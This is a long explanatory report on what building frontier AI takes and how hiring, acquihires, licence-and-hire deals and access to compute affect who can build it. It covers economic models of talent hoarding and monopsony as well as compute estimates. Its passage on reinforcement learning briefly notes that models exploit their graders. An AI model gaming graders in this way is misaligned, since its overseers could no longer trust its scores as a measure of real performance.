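# Who Can Build Frontier AI: Company Deals, Hiring and the Movement of Researchers

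## What building a frontier model takes, and who builds one

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Very few companies, known as frontier developers, train such models, while far more build products on other companies' models. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead, and several others in the United States and China follow at varying distances.

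Building a frontier model takes computing hardware, money and people who know how to do the work. Large technology firms have spent billions of dollars hiring researchers from one another and from start-ups. Sometimes they buy the start-up, and sometimes they license its technology and hire its leaders. Researchers have also left large firms to found competitors. Observers disagree about whether this movement concentrates or spreads the ability to build frontier AI, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what the work involves.

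### The inputs

Compute is computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres. A developer needs it to run experiments, train the model and then run it for users, and these uses compete for the same chips. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, put the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. That total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, largely because a few very large companies were building data centres.

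Data means the text, code, images and recordings a model learns from and, increasingly, sets of tasks with a way to grade the answers. Carefully selected data can do much to make up for a model's smaller size. According to Stanford HAI, the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched the far larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because its developers pruned and cleaned their data. "Matched" slightly overstates the result, since OLMo 3 scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, while every other model in the comparison scored above 91%.

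Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure for training it. Developers used to publish much of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

Few companies in any industry can raise as much money as building a frontier model takes. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026), a blog post, put Anthropic's compute commitments at $895 billion, with annualized revenue of about $81 billion, and OpenAI's at $750 billion, with annualized revenue of about $70 billion.

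People are the hardest input to measure. They include the researchers who choose which ideas to test and the engineers who keep thousands of chips working as one machine. Their skill can partly make up for a shortage of other inputs. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with American models, despite having less compute, by using it more efficiently. US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of narrowing the gap by training on American models, but analysts thought this was only part of the explanation.

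Much of what experienced staff contribute is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and find hard to pass on in writing. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, and *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (Simić, Olarte Martinez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes his remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Some tacit knowledge can be made explicit, though. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to work out the unstated knowledge behind experts' decisions and help novices acquire it. It is unclear whether that would work for the people who train AI models, but a lot of their work already leaves a trace in code and logs, which the employer keeps when they leave.

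### The stages of the work

**Pretraining** comes first. The developer feeds the model a huge amount of data and adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss measures the model's prediction error. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Before it starts, staff must choose the size of the model, the mix of data and the learning rate (how big each adjustment is), mostly based on small trial runs whose results may not hold at full scale.

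Once a training run has started, the team has to keep it stable, and the published record on this is unusually good. A common fault is the loss spike, a sudden jump in a loss curve that had been falling smoothly. *COPUS* (2026) contains a short history of remedies. Google's engineers met roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. They recovered by going back to a copy saved about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch of data that had triggered the spike. The team that trained OPT lowered the learning rate and restarted. More recent teams have automated the decision, using software that ignores narrow spikes, which pass without help, and rolls the run back only for wide ones.

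In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers tried to prevent loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training error, by filtering out the data that triggered them in a small model. Skipping as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but the model then learned less well overall, and the researchers found no pattern in the tokens that would give engineers a rule to use in a real run. Experience from one run also does not reliably carry over to the next. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, including those in branches that the engineers abandoned. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a newer family of open models, used the same test for spikes (a loss far above its recent median, relative to its recent variation) and found that they persisted late into training.

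Staff leave some faults unfixed. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes dips in the loss that recurred 16 times in each phase of training. The engineers traced them to duplicate samples, which their sorting method had placed at the same position in each of 16 slices of data. Removing the duplicates would have been awkward, so they continued training. Other faults go undetected without the right monitoring. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from a Chinese team, describes a model with parts called experts, only some of which work on any one token. The team found that experts could stop functioning while the statistics on how work was shared among them still looked healthy. They built monitoring for this and two other instabilities, and finished the run with a single loss spike.

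So engineers can write much of this down, and some do. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose accounts a newcomer would most want to read, disclose the least.

**Reinforcement learning and other later training** turn the pretrained model into something useful. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) that it had started from a larger base model than before and run reinforcement learning for longer, on a harder mix of tasks weighted towards problems that take many hours. A competitor can learn the general approach from this description, but its staff still have to choose the tasks, write graders that the model cannot exploit, notice when it exploits them anyway, and decide when more training has stopped helping.

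**Evaluation** continues throughout this work. Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside company that benchmarks models, combines nine sets of tests into an Intelligence Index, with a quarter of the weight each on office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. It now bases 60% of the index on private questions or answers, because public ones can end up in training data. The choice of tests strongly affects how models compare. When the company introduced the current version in October 2026, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download, or soon will be able to) widened from 3 points to 12. A developer's staff also have to decide which of their own tests to trust, and whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a broken test.

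**Running the model for users** requires deciding how much computing to use for each answer. Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task. Engineering also matters. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon took about 21 minutes per task, compared with about 36 for its predecessor, Carbon, and scored a point higher. Outsiders can measure the speed and look up the price, but it is much harder for them to see how Google's engineers made the model faster.

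### Who is at the frontier

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and test scores are consistent with this. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), dated 17 November, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third place a day later.

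The ranking of leading AI developers changes within weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed SpaceXAI level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic in August. Google was then partway through more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its lighter "Flash" class, a gap that ended with the release covered in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). By 28 October Google had the top model on Artificial Analysis' index, but three weeks later two rivals were ahead of it again.

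SpaceXAI and Meta make up the next tier. Meta calls its model a frontier model in *Muse Wonder* (2026), and some measures support this. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7 both beat the Google model that then led the overall index on a test of long office tasks. Muse Wonder also came fourth in late November on Arena, a site where users vote blind between answers, three places above Claude Fable 5.2. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings, cautions that the votes reflect taste more than ability and that small gaps are effectively ties. Amazon and Nvidia also build models.

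*China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) singles out the Chinese companies Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Gul's much longer list includes ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Gul argues that dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models, compared with only a handful of American ones. These companies are good evidence that newcomers can get close to the frontier, but weaker evidence that they can reach it. In the October index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 against the leader's 58, and the best open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 32.

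### How a firm obtains expertise

A company that lacks the know-how to build a frontier model can get it from people who have it. There are several ways to do this, and they differ in who gets the money and who ends up owning what. Larkfield, an invented start-up, has 50 people: 3 founders, 12 researchers who have trained a model together, and 35 others. Investors own 60% of the shares, the founders 25% and the other employees 15%. Larkfield owns its model and its code. A much larger firm is interested in getting its know-how.

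The simplest option is to hire individuals. The large firm offers jobs to three of the researchers, who receive salaries, bonuses and shares in their new employer. Larkfield's owners get nothing, but the company keeps its technology and its other 47 people. The three who leave may take their general knowledge with them, but not Larkfield's code or trade secrets.

If the firm instead hires a group, say ten of the twelve researchers at once, the payments look the same, but the firm gets people who already know how to work together. Some of what they know is shared only among them, such as who spotted which fault and whose hunches to trust. Larkfield still owns its model but has almost nobody left who could train the next one.

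In an acquihire, a firm buys a whole company mainly to employ its staff. The word, a blend of "acquisition" and "hire", dates from 2005. Suppose the price is $200 million and all shares count equally. Investors with 60% of the shares receive $120 million, founders with 25% receive $50 million, and staff with 15% receive $30 million, though buyers commonly hold back part of the employees' money until they have stayed for some time. Most of the 50 people move to the buyer, which also owns the model and the code and often shuts the product down.

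A licence-and-hire deal, often called a reverse acquihire in the industry, gets much of the same result without a takeover. The large firm pays Larkfield, say, $150 million to use its technology and hires the founders and the twelve researchers. Larkfield continues to exist and still owns the technology. In some versions the large firm buys part of the company instead of a licence. Microsoft's 2024 arrangement with Inflection is a well-known case. The money goes to Larkfield, which may pass some or all of it on to shareholders, so how the other 35 people fare depends on the shares they hold and on what the remaining company does next.

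When a firm buys a minority stake, no one has to change employers. The firm pays $50 million for new shares amounting to 20% of Larkfield, and the money goes to the start-up to spend on chips and salaries. Larkfield keeps its staff and technology. The firm gets a share of any future profits and perhaps a board seat or early access to the models, but much less access to expertise than if it employed the experts.

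All five routes are open to a firm with enough money, but people who study how firms have used them disagree about what limits entry to the frontier. Some think large firms limit it by buying or hiring away teams that could have become rivals. Others think the limit is compute and the money to pay for it, and that researchers go where those are. A third group thinks the limit is know-how, which researchers take with them when they leave, so new competitors begin when people leave the leading companies.

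## The view that large firms gain control by buying teams

Critics of licence-and-hire deals think large firms use them to absorb potential competitors. In February 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden complained about six deals in a letter to the two federal competition authorities, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They wrote that three of the deals, Meta's with Scale AI (which labels training data), Google's with Windsurf (a coding assistant) and Nvidia's with Groq (a chip designer), "function as de facto mergers". If nothing stops such deals, they expect the AI industry to consolidate faster, "which in turn risks driving up prices and choking off innovation."

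Two think tanks have published similar warnings. *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech* (Shannon, 2026), from the Progressive Policy Institute, says the deals "let dominant firms quietly neutralize emerging competitors." *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, warns of "a cycle of defensive consolidation that suppresses innovation."

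This view rests on four premises: few teams can build frontier models, large firms can outbid everyone else for those teams, each team a large firm buys is one fewer rival, and users and workers are worse off as a result.

Software has long depended on small numbers of very good people. John Coyle, a law professor who interviewed Silicon Valley founders and investors, said in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012) that two engineers had written all of Facebook's photo-sharing program, then the largest on the internet. But if Gul is right that dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models, capable teams are less scarce than the prices suggest. Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq were also not trying to build general frontier models. Siegel Singh answers that chips, data, models and applications depend on one another, so a firm that locks up one can hold back the rest. After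 Meta's deal, Google and OpenAI stopped buying data from Scale AI because they feared that Meta would see their proprietary information. The deal hurt Meta's competitors by depriving them of a supplier, not by removing a rival team.

Large firms can offer huge sums, but a start-up with excellent prospects can refuse them. Coyle's interviewees in 2012 had seen acquihires cost between $200,000 and $50 million, and one guessed that the median was $3 million to $6 million. The deals in the senators' letter include about $650 million for Inflection, $2.4 billion for Windsurf, over $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and $20 billion for Groq. Coyle thought that founders and investors mostly know when they have a winner, and that money to keep it going will then be available. OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which existed at the start of 2015, are the obvious examples. Large firms are more likely to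 succeed in buying promising start-ups that cannot raise the billions a frontier model needs.

Whether a purchase removes a rival depends on what the team would have done otherwise. Shannon reports that roughly 80% of Groq's engineers moved to Nvidia and doubts that what remains of Groq can compete. There is some evidence from the pharmaceutical industry that firms buy competitors to shut them down. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) cites a study by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, which estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in that industry were such "killer acquisitions".

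Most acquihired companies were probably not about to become rivals, though. Coyle thought the usual alternative was to close. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025), a review by economists at a consultancy, cites the British competition authority's finding that Inflection was unlikely to become a significant competitor on its own, because its chatbot had stopped gaining users and it had limited capacity to raise capital for further models. This finding counts against the critics' view, because it suggests that a lack of money had already ruled Inflection out as a serious rival before Microsoft arrived. Founders may disagree. Gabor Cselle, whose email company Google bought and shut down in 2010, told the Carnegie Council that he thought it could have succeeded alone.

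The senators predict higher prices for users but do not measure any. Users do lose products they like. Coyle had bought books to read in an app called Stanza, which Amazon acquired and stopped updating. After a change to his phone's software, he could no longer open them. Cselle would answer that Google gave him the chance to improve Gmail, which had hundreds of millions of users. Whether users gain or lose overall will vary from deal to deal.

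Siegel Singh makes the more specific argument that workers lose. On this view, licence-and-hire deals favour investors and selected staff, so talented people will be less willing to join start-ups, and fewer will earn the money to found their own. Caminade and colleagues reply that acquihires are a route into large firms, and that blocking them could make start-ups less attractive to join. They also cite research finding that investors did well from the Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI deals. That is reassuring about investment, but investors' returns don't show how ordinary staff did.

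### Why buy a company to hire its staff

Large firms could hire a start-up's employees directly, since California law generally lets employees move freely. Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, explained the choice to buy the company instead mainly by social norms in Silicon Valley. An engineer who just leaves gives the investors nothing and may find it harder to raise money from them later. Selling the company gets the investors something and lets the founder announce a sale rather than a desertion. Coyle and Polsky add that tax treatment, and the way people perceive gains and losses, make these deals cheaper than they look.

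The extra cost can also be modest. Cselle estimated in 2012 that an ordinary engineer cost a large technology company about $250,000 a year and an acquihired one, who came with a team that already worked together, perhaps $750,000. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, adds that outsiders often cannot tell who in a team did the good work, which makes it risky to hire its members individually. Buying the company also brings its patents, which do not move with its engineers.

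Some economists find these explanations incomplete. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, point out that firms regularly hire whole teams directly and that buyers break up more than 20% of the teams they acquihire. They also note that the tax advantage is legally questionable.

Coyle and Polsky's account still fits the newer deals quite well, since the licence fee can go to the investors. The package usually includes a promise by the start-up not to sue over the loss of its staff, according to *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Competition on the Merits. On Coyle and Polsky's account, a firm may pay a great deal for a team without planning to keep it from anyone else. To show that firms buy teams in order to concentrate the field, critics need to explain why a firm would pay more than the team is worth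 to it.

### Talent hoarding

Benkert and colleagues model talent hoarding, which they define as employing people who could work more productively elsewhere. Two equal firms compete in one market, and an entrepreneur runs a start-up in an unrelated market, so the start-up could never have competed with its buyer. Each firm knows whether it is a good or a poor match for the start-up's staff, but knows only that the other is a good match with probability λ. Firm 1 discovers the start-up and can make an offer. If it doesn't, or the entrepreneur declines, firm 2 can make an offer, and then the game ends.

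A buyer and a start-up earn more together than they would have separately if they are a good match, and less if they are a poor one. Either way, the purchase makes the buyer more efficient, which tends to reduce its competitor's profit, and a good match reduces it more.

Firm 2 moves last and has nothing to pre-empt, so it buys only if it is a good match. Firm 1 always buys if it is a good match. If it is a poor one, it has to weigh a certain small loss against a possible large one. Suppose that each firm earns 20 and the start-up 5, and that a poorly matched buyer would earn 23 before paying for the start-up. After paying 5 it has 18, which is 2 less than it started with. But if it holds back and firm 2 turns out to be a good match, firm 1's profit drops to 14, a loss of 6. Buying makes sense once 6λ is at least 2, so once the chance of a well-matched competitor is at least one in three.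 The general condition is

λ ≥ (S + P − B) / (P − R)

where S is the start-up's profit, P is each firm's ordinary profit, B is what a poorly matched buyer earns before paying the price, and R is what a firm earns after its competitor has bought the team and is a good match for it.

Benkert and colleagues then ask when a ban on acquihires would help consumers. Every purchase helps consumers if the start-up's own product is worth very little to them, and every purchase hurts them if it is worth a great deal. In between, a ban can help only for middling values of λ. When λ is low, poorly matched firms don't buy, so only the good deals happen. When λ is high, poorly matched firms buy too, but most buyers are good matches.

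An authority would need to know these probabilities to set the right rule, and it probably wouldn't know them. So Benkert and colleagues warn that strict rules can block useful deals, and conclude that the balance of benefit and harm "remains an open question."

They also find that hoarding people is worse than hoarding technology. A buyer with technology that a competitor could use better can license it to that competitor, and both gain. It cannot do that with employees, because it doesn't own them. Google's licence from Windsurf and Nvidia's from Groq were non-exclusive, so other firms could in principle still license the technology, but they could no longer get the people as easily. In the model, a minority stake with the power to block a later sale is a cheaper way to pre-empt a competitor, which makes inefficient deals more common but each of them less wasteful.

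One objection to the basic model is that it relies on one firm finding the team before the other. Competition on the Merits calls it implausible that only one company would know about a team worth billions. That seems right for well-known AI researchers. Benkert and colleagues had small, obscure start-ups in mind, and they cite an FTC study of unreported purchases by five large technology companies from 2010 to 2019, which found that about 65% of the purchases cost less than $25 million. They also modelled the case where both firms know about the team and bid at the same time, and found that hoarding becomes less common but does not disappear.

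For example, a team might be worth 6 to a dominant firm and 10 to a rival, and the dominant firm might lose 8 in profits on its existing business if the rival gets the team. The dominant firm ends up with 6 − p if it wins at price p and −8 if it loses, so it is willing to bid up to 14. The rival stops at 10, so the dominant firm wins at just over 10. This leaves it about 4 worse off than if nobody had bid, instead of 8 worse off if the rival had won. The team then produces 6 at the dominant firm, when it would have produced 10 at the rival.

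The result depends heavily on the 8 that the dominant firm stands to lose. If it had only 3 to lose, it would stop bidding at 9, and the team would go to the rival. The result also depends on the rival losing nothing if the dominant firm wins. If the rival stood to lose 5, it would bid up to 15 and get the team. The poorly matched firm wins when the two firms' combined profit would be higher if it bought the team than if the rival did. In the example, the totals are 6 and 2. Benkert and colleagues think this is unlikely when the firms sell identical products, but possible when each has many loyal customers.

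The model predicts more hoarding by dominant firms than by their challengers, because dominant firms have more to lose. Hoarding disappears when there are many competitors, since no single purchase hurts any of them much, but adding a third firm to a market of two can make hoarding more common. Frontier AI has three leading developers and a few more close behind, and the model makes no general prediction for that number of firms.

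Nobody has measured how much hoarding there is in AI. The model predicts that firms will hire more than they otherwise would and, under some conditions, lay off more in a downturn. Benkert and colleagues see some support for this in the tech industry's 2022 layoffs, though they don't attribute those layoffs to hoarding alone.

### Monopsony power

Bar-Isaac and colleagues look at the same kind of purchase from the employee's side. They assume that only a few employers can make full use of a specialist's skills. Buying one of those employers brings in its staff and also removes a company that would have bid for them.

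Suppose an engineer's work is worth 10 a year to a start-up and 12 to a large firm. She prefers the start-up, and working there is worth an extra 3 to her. No employer can pay her less than 4. If nobody else is bidding, the start-up pays her 4, so the job is worth 7 to her in total. If the large firm tries to hire her directly, it can offer up to 12. The start-up then keeps her by paying 9, which with the extra 3 matches that offer and raises her total from 7 to 12.

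If the large firm buys the start-up instead, the owners sell for 6, since they were making 10 − 4 = 6 from her work. The large firm then pays her 4, because no one else is bidding. It has spent 10 to get work worth 12, and she is worse off than if it had never shown up. The purchase is also wasteful, because she and her employer together were getting 13 from her job at the start-up and now get 12. Shares in the start-up wouldn't protect her unless they gave her some control over the sale.

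In some versions of the model, hiring a few employees directly may be cheaper than buying the start-up if it has many more employees than the large firm can use. But if the large firm can credibly threaten to poach staff after a failed bid, the owners will accept a lower price, and the firm may buy the start-up even when its staff would have been more productive staying there.

Employers have tried to hold down competition for engineers. Bar-Isaac and colleagues note that Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe once agreed not to poach one another's staff, which cost them $415 million when it came to light. But their model and the hoarding model need nearly opposite conditions. A firm hoards a team because it fears that another firm wants it, while monopsony power requires that hardly any other firm does. Bar-Isaac and colleagues accept that other potential buyers would weaken the motive. The prices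 large firms have paid for AI teams suggest that several of them want the leading researchers, so hoarding is the more plausible worry for those people. Monopsony power is more plausible for their less famous colleagues, who have fewer offers and no say in the deal.

### Whether the staff stay

Both models assume the buyer can keep the people, at least for a while. Kim tested this with US Census Bureau records on 3,700 purchases of high-tech start-ups under ten years old, made between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared 230,000 acquired employees with 1.6 million regular hires made by the same buyers in the same year, matching them on pay, age and sex. The main results leave out founders and the earliest employees because the study was about people who had no say in the sale.

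In the first year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired employees left, compared with 12% of the matched hires. The gap then narrowed, and over three years the acquired employees were about 15% more likely to leave. The best-paid quarter of acquired staff left more often than the rest, but only from the second year, perhaps because they were waiting for shares they had been promised. Kim argues that acquired staff leave more often because, unlike ordinary hires, they did not choose their employer. Kim also found that acquired staff were more likely to leave when the buyer was less entrepreneurial than the start-up, while this mismatch made almost no difference to whether ordinary hires left.

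The records don't show who resigned and who was fired. Kim tried to limit the problem by counting only people who had worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, and found that those who left were not noticeably more likely to become unemployed than other leavers. The records also lack job titles and contracts, so they can't show whether engineers left more often than sales staff.

Competition on the Merits treats high turnover as evidence against the hoarding worry, because a competitor that missed a team can hire its members when they leave. This is a fair point about permanent control, but it is weaker against a purchase meant to delay a competitor, since about two-thirds of the acquired staff were still with the buyer after a year and leading AI models can lose their place in weeks. Hiring people as they leave one at a time also doesn't put the original team back together. Kim found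 that each earlier start-up purchase was associated with a fall of 0.9 percentage points in departures caused by mismatch, so the firms that buy the most teams may be best able to keep them.

The numbers are hard to apply to today's deals because the purchases were full takeovers made years before the AI boom. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer usually chooses whom to hire, founders included, and those people can refuse. In *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the version Kim published in 2024, the gap in departures was smaller where the founders stayed, where employees had spent longer at the start-up, and where the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. Licence-and-hire deals bring the founders across but usually separate the team from the company it built, so these findings suggest a smaller gap in the first respect and a larger one in the second.

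Some of the people who leave later compete with the buyer. Kim (2024), in *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition*, gives the example of Hybritech, a San Diego biotechnology company that the drug maker Lilly bought in 1986. Most of its senior managers left soon afterwards, and former employees started companies, including Amylin and IDEC, that became Lilly's competitors.

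## The view that researchers follow computing power and money

A large firm that buys a team still has to give it chips, and people who hold the second view think access to chips decides who can build a frontier model. Money buys compute, compute makes researchers more productive, and researchers go where they can do and earn the most. On this account, buying teams is more a consequence of concentration than a cause. Inflection's leaders, for instance, left a company that was short of capital for one with plenty.

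A researcher can resign and start at another company within weeks, but nobody can build a data centre that fast, and researchers who leave can't take the chips with them. A researcher whose idea needs 5,000 chips for a month has only a handful of possible employers. So when researchers and compute are in different places, the researchers usually move. If this view is right, the frontier developers should be the companies with access to the most compute, and a developer that loses good people should recover as long as it keeps its chips.

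### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Hyperscalers are the few companies that own very large data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about 25%. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, and their share has been falling.

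Epoch AI starts with estimates of how many AI chips manufacturers have sold. It divides the chips among buyers using financial filings, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. It then converts every type of chip into H100 equivalents by comparing top speeds on 8-bit arithmetic. Chips' speed in use differs from their top speed, and the division among buyers is uncertain. For Google's own chips, the estimate runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100 equivalents. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate that Epoch AI cites puts smuggling at over 100,000 chips in 2024, about half a percent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Even several times that number would not bring China close to the American total.

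Chip ownership is a poor guide to who builds frontier models. Anthropic is a leading developer but owns very few chips, while Microsoft and Amazon own far more and are not leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running models, regardless of who owns it.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
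|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These are the five American developers at or near the frontier, as the compute view predicts. But Epoch AI chose them because they were leading developers, and it knows little about how much Microsoft and Amazon spend on their own models, so the match partly reflects which companies it included. The companies' ranking by compute also matches their ranking by capability only loosely. SpaceXAI used about a third as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025 and caught up with it on Artificial Analysis' index the following August, although by then it had been adding chips quickly.

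Some of these numbers are much firmer than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how it estimated them. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, gave a similar figure of 1.64 million.

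The Anthropic figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI. It put Google DeepMind's share at between 32% and 67%, and Meta Superintelligence Labs' at between 33% and 80%, a range the documentation calls "pretty rough". Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute.

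### How companies lead on rented chips

OpenAI and Anthropic can lead while renting chips because the owners of most chips have other uses for them. About half of Google's AI computing serves its cloud business, including renting chips to Anthropic. Google uses much of the rest, and Meta much of its own, to choose advertisements and recommend content. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which left plenty for a company with money to bid for.

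OpenAI and Anthropic had the money. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, faster than the world's total. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This helped it rent Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor SpaceXAI. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the prospectus of SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, lists a cloud agreement at $1.25 billion a month that runs to May 2029.

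The evidence therefore supports the claim that capital decides more strongly than the claim that owning compute does. Renting compute has drawbacks. The SpaceX agreement can be cancelled, and several of the companies that rent compute to Anthropic build competing models. Developers may also run out of chips to bid for. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow theirs fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

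Google is a good test of this view because it has owned the most compute throughout. In July 2026 it was months late with its most powerful model. *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (Axios, 2026) cites half a dozen current and former employees who said poor morale was contributing to the delays. Two weeks later, several of Google's most senior engineers left to found a company. If compute were all that mattered, Google would not have fallen behind schedule.

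Yet Google recovered quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had predicted that Google would first top Artificial Analysis' index around November 2027, and Google did so on 28 October 2026. This only weakly supports the idea that a developer with enough chips can survive losing famous people, because a model released in October was probably well under way by August, and the people who left had presumably worked on it. Their absence would affect later models.

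### Compute per researcher

Compute may also help a company to recruit. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised his new laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher". In an interview quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*, he said this was an advantage "not just for doing the work, but for attracting the best people." Compute per researcher is the computing power a developer has for research, divided by the number of its research staff. A researcher with more of it spends less time waiting for chips and can test bolder ideas.

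Developers don't publish the ratio, so any estimate is rough. The easiest substitute is a developer's total compute divided by its total number of employees. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents and, according to The Information, 770 employees, or roughly 130 H100 equivalents per employee. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,000 in June 2026. Dividing the 1.19 million H100 equivalents Anthropic used at the end of 2025 by that headcount gives roughly 240 per employee. The true figure for the end of 2025 was probably higher, because Anthropic was hiring fast and had fewer employees then.

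This substitute can be quite inaccurate. If half of a company's compute goes to research and a third of its employees are researchers, the real ratio is one and a half times as high. OpenAI used about 900,000 H100 equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025, so each researcher had 900 if there were 1,000 of them, and 300 if there were 3,000. On the middle estimate of its compute, Meta Superintelligence Labs would have had a higher ratio than Anthropic's 240 if it employed fewer than about 4,200 people. Zuckerberg's promise therefore depended as much on how many people he hired as on how many chips he bought, because each new recruit lowered the ratio.

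Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or nearly $1.4 million for each of 5,000 employees. Moving to a company with twice the compute may be worth more to an ambitious researcher than a large raise.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

How much compute decides depends on whether good researchers can do without it. Economists often study questions like this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, a formula for how two inputs combine to produce an output. Here the output is research:

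F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is the labour of researchers, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a firm can replace one input with the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements, like cooks and ovens in a kitchen, when it is below 1.

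Suppose the weights are equal (γ = ½) and a developer starts with one unit each of researchers and chips, so that output is 1. If it doubles its researchers and buys no chips, output rises by 47% at an elasticity of σ = 2.6. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is about 0.62, and 2 raised to that power is 1.53. The average of 1 and 1.53 is about 1.27, and raising that to the power σ/(σ−1), or 1.625, gives 1.47.

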